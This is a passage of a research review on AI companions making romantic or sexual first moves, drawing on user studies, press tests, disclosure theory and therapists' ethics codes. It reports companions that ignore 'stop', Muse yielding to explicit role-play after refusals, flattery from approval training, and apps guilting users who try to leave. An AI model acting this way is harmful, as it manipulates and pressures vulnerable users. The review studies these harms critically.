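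Other members wanted the companion to go first but were unsure how to let it. One loved a companion but had no idea how other people's companions came to be "down for a relationship", and did not want to force it. Another member proposed on one knee, and the companion declined, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The member kept courting it until it relented. The pressure in this case came from the user, and a companion's refusal evidently gives way to persistence quite easily.

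Many members said they had not been looking for a companion. The researchers found that the relationship began unintentionally in 10.2% of posts and deliberately in 6.5%. Most of the unintended relationships (6.6% of posts) began when the member was using the model for a practical task, and others began when the member was using it for entertainment or out of curiosity. Far more posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI models (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%), although Replika's users have their own forums.

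The study's abstract presents unplanned beginnings as the general pattern, which is somewhat more than the figures support. Five posts in six did not say how the relationship began. Among those that did, about 61% described it as unplanned. Saying so has some social benefit, because a person who fell in love by accident seems less lonely than one who went looking for it. The researchers themselves observe that newcomers stress the "organic" growth of their relationships and often add that they have friends, families and jobs.

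"Unplanned" also doesn't mean that the model made the first move. One member had worked with a companion for months on poetry and problem-solving, and the account describes the romance as coming from both of them. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding cute emoji and then endearments, and later named it Edgar Bloom. Without transcripts, the study can show that practical use often came before romance in these stories, but not whether the user or the model wrote the first romantic sentence.

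The same posts describe more good than harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classified 25.4% as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting net harm. Users described less loneliness in 12.2% of posts and better mental health in 6.2%. They acknowledged emotional dependency in 9.5%, described losing touch with reality in 4.6% and avoiding relationships with people in 4.3%, and mentioned suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. The posts also come from the most popular part of a forum that exists to support such relationships, just as the Replika sample comes from people who were already unhappy. Much of each result was therefore to be expected, and even together the samples don't show what share of users would welcome a first move.

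Users who welcome a first move from the model are not necessarily looking mainly for sex. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Of the 970 posts that focused on the relationship, about 46% concerned companionship, about 46% romance and 8% sexual content. People may be more willing to discuss love than sex in public, but the gap is wide. A rule that covered only sexual initiative would leave out most of what these users discuss.

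### Press tests of Meta's assistants

Journalists have also tested companions directly. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would steer conversations towards sex, including with testers who posed as minors. BGR's *Meta AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users* reports that Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative but closed sexual role-play to accounts registered to minors. The Donut (2025), summarising the same investigation, wrote that the chatbots would take part in sexual discussions and "sometimes escalate" them, but it did not give a frequency.

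Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than a typical chatbot, and users can give it a name, an avatar and a manner of speaking. A general assistant with those features is close to a companion. The Hungarian site PCWPlus' *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni* recounts that a WIRED reporter found in October that Muse would go along with the most explicit conversations. Meta replied that Muse is for people aged 18 and over and permits conversations on adult themes.

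*'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, gives the fullest account of a Muse test. Vanniall, an adult performer, pretended to be a fan who wanted to practise meeting her at a convention, and asked Muse to play her. Muse agreed to a friendly meeting but declined when she added that the character shouldn't refuse anything. It declined again when she suggested that it look up her professional work and use that to decide what she would consent to. After some further prompting, it produced an explicit role-play in which the character said yes to every advance and, in Cole's description, escalated each one.

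This test is limited evidence about initiative. The tester raised the sexual scenario and pressed for it after two refusals, so the user led the escalation. Whatever the companion added afterwards was already at the top of the scale and could not register as a further rise. The test does show that a model can refuse and then give in within one conversation. It also suggests that a five-level scale is too coarse for sexual exchanges, because a companion that intensifies a scene at every turn is leading in some sense, even when the user opened the subject.

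### Imitation of romantic writing

No published experiment seems to have varied the possible causes one at a time and counted the model's advances, so the evidence for every explanation is indirect. The most basic explanation is that models imitate their training text.

A language model's training texts include love stories, in which two people typically confide in each other, find themselves alone, and eventually one of them makes the first move. When a model continues such a story, nothing in particular leads it to leave that move to the user's character. A companion app's persona, narrated gestures and late-night setting all make the text look more like fiction, and so make a fictional continuation more likely. In romantic fiction, a first refusal often only delays the romance. A model that follows this pattern would persist after a user says no, though nobody has shown that this is why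 Replika did.

Replika's history loosely fits this explanation. In March 2020 the company began using GPT-2, an early language model, to generate replies, and that June it gained access to the larger GPT-3. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the change probably reduced the share of replies written by people, and they note that complaints about sexual behaviour rose at about the same time. But the pandemic was also bringing in new and lonelier users. Models certainly imitate their training text, because they are trained to predict it. The evidence that romantic fiction in particular drives unprompted advances is weak, and getting much better evidence would require a model trained without such fiction.

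### Training on immediate approval

The scores developers use to adjust a model often come from raters who compare two answers, or from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These scores usually reflect how a reply seemed at the time, not whether the person was glad of it a month later.

Training on users' ratings could favour flirtation even if most users dislike it. In an invented example, a companion flirts with 100 people who have not flirted first. Thirty enjoy it, and ten of them press thumbs-up. Of the seventy who do not, only five press thumbs-down, while twenty close the app and never return. The developer's data contain ten votes in favour and five against, so training makes the next version flirt more. The twenty who left cannot rate that version, and the remaining users like flirting more, on average, than the original hundred did.

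Something like the first half of this has happened with flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Researchers comparing 100 models have also found a rise in relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings or showing personal investment, though users' approval is only one possible reason.

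The evidence is thinner for sexual advances. Replika's chief executive said in August 2021 that the app ran on the company's own version of GPT-2, adjusted using feedback from users. Namvarpour and colleagues think this less constrained model may have contributed to the rise in complaints. They also cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more inclined to start offensive exchanges with chatbots. They point out that a model trained on these users' feedback may suit other people badly. Some reviewers had come to a similar theory on their own and blamed other users for corrupting the chatbot.

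Training on approval could still explain the advances even though reviewers repeatedly downvoted them without result. Developers typically pool such votes to shape a later version of the model for everybody, so one person's votes can have little effect. The evidence is therefore fairly good that training on approval produces flattery, but only suggestive that it produces advances.

### The pull of a long conversation

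A model continues the text it is given, which includes the recent conversation. After fifty playful messages, a playful reply is the most likely continuation, and a slightly bolder one is nearly as likely. Once the bolder reply is in the transcript and the user has not objected, it becomes part of the pattern too. The conversation therefore tends to stay bolder until someone changes the subject or complains.

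Small chances add up under these conditions. Suppose that one reply in fifty is one level more intimate than the conversation so far, and that the user goes along with it half the time. Over 200 exchanges, the user would accept an average of two increases (200 × 1/50 × 1/2), enough to move from friendly to romantic. Someone who talks to a companion every evening could reach 200 exchanges quickly. The numbers are invented, and real conversations will be less regular, but the example shows how a model that rarely oversteps in a short test could do so routinely in a relationship.

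A well-known case supports this. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had questioned it for a long time about its rules and hidden wishes, but he had not flirted with it. Bing had no romantic persona, and Microsoft was not selling a romantic mode. Microsoft, which could inspect the system, said that very long sessions could confuse the model and draw it into a tone the company had not intended. It briefly limited conversations to five exchanges.

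The influence of earlier text can evidently help the user too. Members of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied rely on much the same effect to keep a companion's tone the way they like it. One advises others to tell the companion whenever its tone slips and to praise it when it gets the tone right, because with enough repetition "it becomes yours". Members also save a description of the companion's voice and paste it into the standing instructions when the model drifts.

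It also helps explain why "stop" so often fails. An objection is one line in a history that may contain hundreds of intimate ones. It has no influence once the conversation is too long for the model to read in full and the app drops the older part, or when a stored summary includes the romance but omits the objection. One Replika reviewer had told the chatbot that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but on the second day it talked dirty to them anyway. The Maoxiang companion that cited the stage of the relationship in effect gave the same explanation, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

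There is moderate evidence that the length of an interaction explains slow escalation in long relationships, based on a plausible mechanism and one company's diagnosis. But an advance in the seventh message must have another cause. Of the 79 reviewers who complained of early sexual talk, some said it began within five minutes.

### Personas and affection scores

A persona can be that cause. Like Mara's, it is in the text before the user types anything. Most popular characters on Character.AI have a persona that sets up an intimate relationship.

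A user can talk to a persona without knowing what is in it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, the same woman whose companion apologised and carried on, began a romance on Character.AI with a character that another user had based on one in a novel. She had not read the book, and he seemed like a gentleman. He turned out to be possessive, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to leave. The character in the book had a mental illness, and the model may have been playing the part as written.

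An operator can also tie the persona to a score. The app awards points when the user is kind, or just keeps talking, and at a certain total it replaces the character's instructions with a more intimate set. The score need not appear in the model's input. Someone who has just mentioned the weather may get a flirtatious answer because that message took them past the threshold. Users who know about the score and are trying to reach the next level have arguably accepted that level in advance, but for users who don't know about it, the change is a model-led escalation that the operator scheduled and they never accepted.

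xAI's Ani is the usual example, but the reports about it are hard to check. After its release in July 2025 users described an affection score that unlocked more revealing behaviour. They also circulated what they took to be Ani's instructions, which cast it as a jealous girlfriend already in love with the user. Copied instructions are poor evidence, because a model that someone asks for its instructions can make them up. The general point doesn't depend on Ani. Of all the likely causes, the persona has the strongest evidence, since anyone can rewrite one and watch the replies change. It is also the one that least explains advances from a general assistant to which nobody has given a character.

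### Revenue

Revenue affects what a companion does indirectly, by influencing which features the operator builds, which personas it promotes and what it rewards in training. It is therefore a reason for the other causes rather than an alternative explanation.

The clearest sign that the company played a part is in the Replika reviews. A language model can come up with a flirtatious line unaided, but someone at the company had to build the feature that blurs a photograph and puts a payment prompt underneath. The timing also suggests the company's involvement. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies, with erotic ones at first only from female characters. They peaked that December at 2.97% of the month's reviews, as male characters gained the same feature. (The paper's text gives December 2023, which is after its data end.) In early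 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, the company restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply. The timing is not proof, because press coverage of the scandal may have affected what people wrote about. The reviews show that the company was selling what the advances advertised, but not that anyone told the model to make the first move. As late as summer 2024, Replika's Facebook advertisements were promoting flirtation and provocative selfies.

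Meta seems to have made a comparable choice. According to The Donut's summary, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that Mark Zuckerberg had personally pushed to loosen the limits on the company's companions to make them more engaging, including by exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. This is evidence of why Meta loosened the limits and what it allowed, but it doesn't show whether the change made the chatbots initiate intimacy more often.

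The most careful work on commercial incentives looks at a different moment, when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, announcing after four exchanges that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or pretended to hold the user back by force.

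| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell | Carried advertising | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The rate of manipulative replies across the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, and De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims shape what its app does. One exception is weak evidence for that. Rates among the five commercial apps also differ by a factor of more than four, and advertising doesn't explain the difference, since Chai carries advertisements and has the lowest rate. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so the people who wrote those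 personas may be responsible for some of the manipulative replies.

A second experiment tested whether such replies work. The researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, while enjoyment did not explain it for any of the five. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% were polite about it. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so a company that uses them may lengthen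 conversations but lose customers.

The study shows that commercial companions often put emotional pressure on people after only four exchanges, at a point where the operator stands to gain, and that the pressure works in the short run. It did not measure escalation. The findings make it more believable that operators would tolerate or encourage advances for the same reason, but they don't show that operators do. Emotional pressure and escalation may overlap, though. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and the example used in the experiment was a companion pleading that it existed solely for the user. After a few minutes of small talk, many people would read that as a declaration of love. Rescoring the manipulative replies for framing would show how many were also escalations.

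There is strong evidence that romance brings in revenue, but the evidence that operators deliberately have the model initiate it is moderate for Replika and weak elsewhere. Romantic revenue can't be a necessary cause of these advances, because Bing, ChatGPT and either Claude or Gemini made them without a romantic mode to sell. Operators could settle much of this from their own records of when each set of instructions changed, who wrote the first flirtatious message in each conversation, and how many people paid within the hour.

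## Parasocial bonds and the exchange of personal disclosures

Operators' records might show why a companion initiates intimacy, but they could not explain why so many people respond warmly. Researchers were studying one-sided intimacy long before chatbots, beginning with radio and television hosts.

### Intimacy at a distance

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl published a paper in *Psychiatry* about audiences who responded to performers much as they would to friends. They called the apparent conversation "para-social interaction" and the apparent bond a "para-social relationship". They considered the intimacy an illusion because reciprocity between performer and audience "can only be suggested" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*).

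*Our Unseen Friend* (Conner, 2015) lists ways that performers suggested intimacy, drawn from the 1956 paper on parasocial interaction: a casual manner, direct address to the people at home, and small talk that sounded like half of a conversation. Hosts also treated their supporting cast as close friends, so that the viewer felt part of the group. Dave Garroway, a television host who had started in radio, said he used to pretend he was chatting with a friend over a late drink. Conner's own subject, the folk singer Woody Guthrie, called his Los Angeles radio audience "our Unseen Friend" in the late 1930s and assured them that he pictured them.

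Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, quotes Horton and Wohl's observation that the more a performer seems to adjust to the audience's supposed response, the more the audience tends to respond that way. A listener whom the host treats as a confidant can act like one or switch off. Listeners can leave easily and have little responsibility for keeping the relationship going, but Horton and Wohl thought these were only differences of degree from ordinary social life. They saw the lack of mutual influence as the decisive difference. Listeners could choose among the relationships on offer but could not change them, and the performer had to guess how listeners were responding.

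At least one performer declared love before her listeners could say anything to her. The University of Missouri–Kansas City describes Jean King, who from the late 1940s played the Lonesome Gal, a radio girlfriend to every man listening. She called him "sweetie" and "muffin" and often began by saying that she loved him better than anybody else in the world. Horton and Wohl discussed her programme and reported that thousands of listeners wrote to propose marriage. King could not tell which listeners were embarrassed, or press a man harder because of his answer.

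### Whether "parasocial" still fits

A companion model keeps the personal address and changes much of the rest.

| Feature | Broadcast host | Companion model |
|---|---|---|
| Talks as if to one person | Yes | Yes |
| Replies to what that person said | No | Yes |
| Keeps a history with that person | No | Yes, if the app stores it |
| Lets that person change the relationship | Hardly | Yes, within limits the operator sets |
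| Can make an advance | To the whole audience at once | To one person, and again after a refusal |
| Risks rejection by that person | Barely | No |

The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) reports that the Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year and defines it as covering a connection someone feels with a celebrity, a fictional character or an artificial intelligence. Smithsonian Magazine's *Feel a Connection to a Celebrity You've Never Met* reports that the dictionary's editors added artificial intelligence to the definition in September 2025. The same article quotes the psychologist Simone Schnall, who calls parasocial bonds "completely one-sided".

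Researchers who study AI companions are less comfortable with the word "parasocial". *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) keeps the parasocial framework but notes that companions "talk back", which makes people more likely to treat them socially. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) objects that a parasocial attachment forms towards a fixed figure, whereas a companion builds up a history with each user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, treats the bond as a distinct, relationship-like form. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory, originally a theory of infants' bonds with their carers, and classes companions, unlike celebrities, as reciprocal.

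Much of this dispute is about the word "reciprocal". De Freitas uses it for anything that can respond to the individual, including a pet, so a companion clearly qualifies. But reciprocity can also mean that each side cares about the other and has something to lose, and a Replika character that answers every message may still not meet that definition. The radio listener had neither a reply nor a partner who cared, while a companion's user does get replies. "Parasocial" is therefore a misleading description of how the conversation works but may still be a fair description of what the user is talking to.

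Because users can reply to a companion, they can refuse its advances. The Lonesome Gal never heard a "no" from her radio listeners, but a companion can be told "no" and carry on. The balance of information has also reversed. Radio hosts relied on fan mail to learn who was listening, while a companion's operator can see which line kept a user typing.

### Trading disclosures

In their 1973 book *Social Penetration*, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out a theory of how two people become close. What people disclose varies in breadth, the range of subjects they discuss, and in depth, from public facts to private fears. Strangers begin with shallow facts. If that goes well, one of them reveals something slightly more private, the other responds in kind, and both judge whether the rewards of going on outweigh the risks. Each adjusts to the other's pace. They can also retreat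 by no longer discussing some subjects.

In a hypothetical conversation, a man complains about his commute, and a colleague replies that hers gives her time away from a tense household. He can ask about her household, say something about his own, or return to the subject of commuting. If he replied instead that he had never loved his wife, she would probably look for a reason to leave, because his disclosure would be too intimate compared with hers and would put pressure on her to match it.

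Depth of disclosure is separate from framing. People can discuss a bereavement in a wholly friendly conversation, or flirt for an hour without revealing anything. A companion that writes "I'm afraid you'll forget me" makes a deep disclosure while staying at level 1 or 2 of the five-level scale. A rule about flirting or sex would not cover that message, though it may strengthen the user's attachment more than a compliment would.

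Later research put more emphasis on the listener's response. In 1988 Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that a disclosure creates intimacy when the person disclosing feels understood, accepted and cared for. Psychologists call this feeling perceived partner responsiveness. In 1998 Jean-Philippe Laurenceau and colleagues tested the idea by having people record their everyday social interactions over one or two weeks. People felt closer after interactions in which they and their partners had disclosed more, and perceived partner responsiveness accounted for part of the effect. Disclosing emotions mattered more than disclosing facts.

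These theories were not written for machines, but each implies something about a model that goes first.

| Theory | If the model discloses something first | If the model declares love first |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial interaction | The user slips into the part of a confidant | Willing users play along, and others leave |
| Social penetration | The user responds at a similar depth, if the step is small | The user draws back, unless earlier exchanges led up to it |
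| Partner responsiveness | It helps if it fits what the user has just said | It helps only with users who have shown they want it |

In Altman and Taylor's theory, the size of a step toward intimacy matters more than who takes it. A model that escalated gradually would meet less resistance than one that escalated suddenly, and the user would also find the escalation harder to notice. In the responsiveness account, what matters most is how well the companion's behavior fits what the user wants. Persisting after "stop" is about as unresponsive as a partner can be, however tender the words. A companion that remembers a user wants only friendship, and keeps to it, should feel closer as a result.

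### Experiments with chatbots that disclose

People reciprocate a computer's personal disclosures, even absurd ones. In an experiment Youngme Moon published in 2000, a computer asked participants personal questions, in one condition after disclosing something about itself. Before asking about their biggest disappointment in life, for instance, it displayed a message saying that it was rarely used to its full potential because few programs needed its speed. Participants gave more intimate answers when the computer disclosed first and when the questions moved gradually from impersonal to private. Both results fit social penetration theory, although nobody in the study could have thought the computer was confiding in them.

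In a longer test in 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues had 47 people chat with a chatbot for three weeks. The chatbot disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about itself, depending on which of three groups a person was in. When it disclosed more, participants made deeper disclosures in return, felt more intimacy and enjoyed the conversations more. The effect on their disclosures lasted throughout the three weeks. Each group had only about sixteen people, so the study was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

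Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai found in 2021 that a chatbot's self-disclosure could also backfire. Participants discussed something stressful with a partner presented as either a chatbot or a person. The partner offered emotional support, disclosed something about itself, did both or did neither. Support reduced worry more when the partner also disclosed. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the problem at all. Unlike a simple rule of reciprocal disclosure, the responsiveness account predicts this result.

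In the most recent of these experiments, reported in early 2026, Kleinert and colleagues had 492 people exchange answers to personal questions by text with either a person or a modern language model. When the questions were emotionally engaging and participants believed their partner was human, those who talked to the model felt closer to their partner than those who talked to a person. The researchers attributed this to greater self-disclosure in the model's answers. The model's advantage disappeared when they labelled it as an AI. Participants had a single short conversation, so the label might matter less to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

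The experiments largely agree that a model can get people to confide in it by disclosing something first. None of them tested a declaration of love, or a disclosure that the participant had asked the chatbot not to make. Applying their results to romance assumes that an advance works like any other deep disclosure, which is doubtful because making an advance also means asking for something. A large UK trial has since varied how strongly a model seeks a relationship, but its results mainly concern wellbeing.

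### Replika users over time

Marita Skjuve and colleagues in Norway applied social penetration theory to Replika in three studies. The studies are now dated because the app ran on much weaker models at the time, and their participants were people who had chosen a companion app.

For the first study, published in 2021, the researchers interviewed 18 users who had befriended their Replika chatbot. The relationships usually began with curiosity and superficial talk. Users disclosed more as they came to trust Replika, which they found accepting and non-judgmental. Later, they often talked to it less but still valued it. For the second (2022), the researchers interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks and found that most relationships formed gradually, much as Altman and Taylor would expect. But the pace varied considerably, and some users disclosed private things far earlier than others. Technical faults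 and unpredictable replies could set a relationship back. For the third (2023), the researchers gave 28 users a questionnaire every two weeks for 12 weeks and again found several distinct patterns of disclosure instead of a single path from shallow to deep.

The theory predicts gradual disclosure, but it can also explain why people disclose early to a chatbot. People pace themselves because a listener may judge them or gossip, and if they expect neither from a chatbot, they have less reason to wait. A short exchange does little to counter this optimism, because the consequences of confiding in an app may take years to appear.

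People who disclose a lot do not always come to feel close to whatever they disclose to. De Freitas summarises surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. The difference may come from the persona or from the kind of person who installs Replika. The Norwegian studies cannot separate these explanations either. They are good evidence that bonds often deepen through disclosure, but because they did not vary or count who disclosed first, they are not evidence that a model should begin it.

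### Romance as a separate part of the bond

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied people who were already in romances with conversational AI. They interviewed 30 members of a Chinese-language online community, recording over 62 hours, and observed the community. They describe a feedback loop in which users help to create the authenticity they then experience. Members of such communities trade prompts and compare persona settings, so when a companion declares its love, it may be doing so in large part because of what the user wrote.

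One argument is that a companion AI intensifies the emotional state a user already has, because it has no bad days of its own and rarely pushes back. This would explain why the same technology comforts one person and makes another worse. If the argument is right, an unprompted "I love you" could steady someone who is content but deepen the dependence of someone who is desperate, and the model would have to judge which of them it was addressing.

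The interviews can't establish such an effect, because people who are unhappy when interviewed may remember the relationship more negatively, which would look like amplification. Pang and colleagues also count neutral outcomes alongside positive and negative ones, so it is unclear what result would count against the idea. A fair test would record people's mood before they first used a companion and follow them over time.

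Romance may also be a distinct part of the bond rather than its deepest level. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed their own questionnaire to measure the bond rather than borrowing one about human couples. They interviewed 52 Chinese adults aged 18 to 35 who had emotional ties to an AI. Two coders agreed on about 77% of a sample of the transcripts. The researchers turned the themes into questionnaire items, tested these on 673 users, and used factor analysis to find groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The final scale, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), has 20 items in four groups.

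*Emotional realism* is the sense that the AI cares and is sincere, even in someone who knows that it is a program. *Separation anxiety* is distress at losing access to it, and *emotional investment* is what the user puts into the bond. The fourth factor is *romantic intimacy*. Because romance is a separate factor, someone can score high on the other three and low on it. For example, a user might confide in an assistant every night but be appalled if it flirted.

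This is a problem for any model that treats confiding as a step towards courtship. A man who has told a companion about his divorce has shown trust, and perhaps attachment, but on this evidence neither is a good reason to assume he wants a girlfriend. A developer who trained a model to become romantic once disclosures reached a certain depth would be training it to make that mistake.

The finding is limited because factor analysis can only sort the items that researchers include. Of the 52 people interviewed, 35 described their AI as a romantic partner, so the pool of items was likely to contain many about romance. Separate factors can also be closely related, and a single survey does not show whether romance usually follows the other kinds of bonding or develops at the same time. Researchers could find out by giving new users the questionnaire every month and recording who made the first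 romantic move.

### Unequal risk

Telling someone something private conveys trust partly because it is risky. A woman who tells a new friend that she was once bankrupt has given him a means of hurting her, so he can reasonably conclude that she trusts him. If she tells him she loves him, she risks humiliation, so she is likely to look for signs that he feels the same first.

A companion's disclosures carry no comparable risk. If Mara tells the man at her counter that her last boyfriend left without a word, his response cannot embarrass her, and the model can produce the same secret for the next customer. Whether this makes her declarations insincere is a separate moral question. The psychological difficulty arises even for users who know how the model works, because people in Moon's study also answered a computer's disclosures with their own.

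When a user answers a companion model's disclosure with a real one, such as the story of his divorce, the operator may keep it for years, and it may be sold if the company goes bankrupt. The user can also be hurt. One woman in Pang and colleagues' study, four months into a close relationship, feared that the platform would change its rules and take her partner away. Her AI partner had assured her that nothing bad could happen to them and that he was committed to her for as long as she existed, but the company running the model had made no such promise.

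Concern for a companion can draw people in, as well as affection. De Freitas argues that a companion that seems distressed makes people want to look after it, and predicts that exchanging disclosures would strengthen this effect by deepening the attachment. Nobody has tested the prediction. Some of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed did describe this kind of care. Five spoke of feelings such as guilt at neglecting the AI or anger during a disagreement, and four spoke of responding to its moods, for instance by comforting it.

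Letting the user go first solves only part of the problem. The model still risks nothing by answering with confidences of its own, and the exchange can still feel more mutual than it is. But the user has at least chosen to raise the subject. A user responding to an invented secret may confide out of a mistaken sense of obligation. Meng and Dai's experiment suggests that a companion can do without such secrets, since emotional support helped people and disclosure by itself did not. For example, a model can ask what a user's divorce has been like, and remember the answer, without having a past of its own.

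## Therapists' boundary rules and whether they apply

Therapists are an obvious comparison for a companion model that people confide in. They work in much the same way, asking about a client's divorce, remembering the answer the following week and saying little about their own lives. They also follow one of the strictest rules on intimacy in any profession.

### What the codes require

The American Psychological Association (APA) addresses sexual relationships in therapy in four standards of its ethics code. Standard 10.05 bars psychologists from "sexual intimacies" with current therapy clients. Standard 10.06 extends the ban to anyone the psychologist knows to be a client's close relative, guardian or partner, and psychologists may not end therapy to get around it. Standard 10.07 bars psychologists from accepting former sexual partners as therapy clients.

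Under Standard 10.08, psychologists must wait at least two years after therapy ends before beginning a sexual relationship with a former client, and even then may do so only in "the most unusual circumstances". Those who do must show that they have not exploited the client, in light of seven factors such as the intensity of the therapy and the client's current condition. Another factor is whether the therapist said or did anything during therapy that invited a later relationship. This is the only place in the four standards where it matters who made the first move, and the list includes only the therapist's invitations, not the client's.

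A companion model has no body, so it matters whether these rules cover words. The phrase "sexual intimacies" leaves this unclear. The 2018 framework of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy is clearer, because members undertake not to "behave sexually towards" clients, which a therapist can do in a message. The draft of a new American code, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), changes the phrase to "sexual or sexualized conduct", and its clause on former clients gives text messages as an example. The revision was still unfinished in August 2026, when APA's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, listed a session on the current draft.

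The Australian Psychological Society also requires members to wait at least two years before a sexual relationship with a former client. Even then, the member must first discuss with a senior psychologist whether the former client is still vulnerable, and must encourage the former client to get independent counselling. The society will keep using its own code to govern its members alongside the national regulator's newer one, according to IAAP, an international association of applied psychologists.

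### The reasons for the ban

People tell a therapist things they would tell nobody else, often at a bad time in their lives, and learn little about the therapist in return. The therapist learns what kind of attention a client is missing, and the client has a strong reason not to upset the person treating them. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, a review of the research, compares clients' trust in a therapist to patients' trust in a surgeon, whom they allow to cut them open because they expect it to be done only for their benefit. A therapist accepts a fee and a licence on the same understanding. Once a therapist starts a sexual relationship with a client, the sessions begin to serve the therapist's wishes, and the client loses the help they came for.

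Psychoanalysts also justify boundary rules by pointing to transference, the tendency of clients to direct at the therapist feelings and expectations formed in earlier relationships, especially with their parents. A client who falls in love with a therapist may be responding mostly to the role, since the therapist is attentive, rarely loses patience and asks for nothing beyond the fee. A therapist who acted on that love would be taking advantage of feelings that the treatment had stirred up.

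*Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* argues that using transference to settle questions about former patients causes confusion and can have bad consequences for practitioners. The ban on sex with current clients can be justified without transference, because the client depends on the therapist and the therapist has promised to help.

The rule against sex with patients goes back to the Hippocratic Oath, and therapists have often broken it. Freud warned his followers about such contact, but in the 1960s and 1970s some American therapists encouraged it to free patients from inhibition, according to ISTSS, an international society for the study of traumatic stress. Opinion turned in the 1980s, when feminists studying rape heard accounts of sexual misconduct in therapy.

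### How good the evidence of harm is

Much of the evidence that sex with a therapist harms patients comes from the therapists they saw next. In a survey published in 1983, Jacqueline Bouhoutsos and colleagues asked psychologists in California whether they had treated patients who had had sex with a previous therapist. About 45% of those who replied had treated at least one. But only 16% replied, and psychologists who had treated such a patient had more reason to, so the true share may have been much lower.

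For *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists* (1991), Pope and Vetter sent a one-page form to 1,320 randomly chosen US psychologists, and 647 completed it. Of these, 323 had seen at least one patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist, for a total of 958 patients. The psychologists judged that 90% of these patients had been harmed. They reported that 14% had attempted suicide and 11% had needed hospital treatment at least partly because of the involvement, and that only 17% of those harmed had fully recovered. Among women, they judged that 95% were harmed when the sex began during therapy and 80% when it began afterwards.

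Pope and Vetter acknowledge the survey's weaknesses. The form did not define harm, so the results depend on each psychologist's opinion and memory. About a third of the patients had been sexually abused as children, which makes it hard to say how much of their distress the therapist caused. The most serious problem is that the survey could include only patients who later saw another therapist, which people who feel harmed are more likely to do.

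The size of this bias depends on how much more likely harmed patients were than unharmed ones to seek another therapist. If they were three times as likely, the 90% in the survey would correspond to 75% of all patients who had been sexually involved with a therapist. If they were nine times as likely, it would correspond to 50%. Other errors make the survey understate harm. Harm can take years to appear, and patients who lost all faith in therapy would never have reached a second therapist. Researchers had also found that therapists who had had sex with a patient were inclined to see no harm in other people's cases.

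Researchers have used other designs that avoid some of these problems. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* lists studies of patients who never returned to therapy, and comparisons with matched groups, such as patients whose therapist had made no sexual contact. A German survey of the general population, *#patientstoo*, found that sexual contact with psychotherapists was notably common, given that only 7–10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy. That finding is evidence of how often such contact happens, not of its effects. The research as a whole strongly supports the view that sex with a therapist often does serious harm, but it doesn't support 90% as a precise rate.

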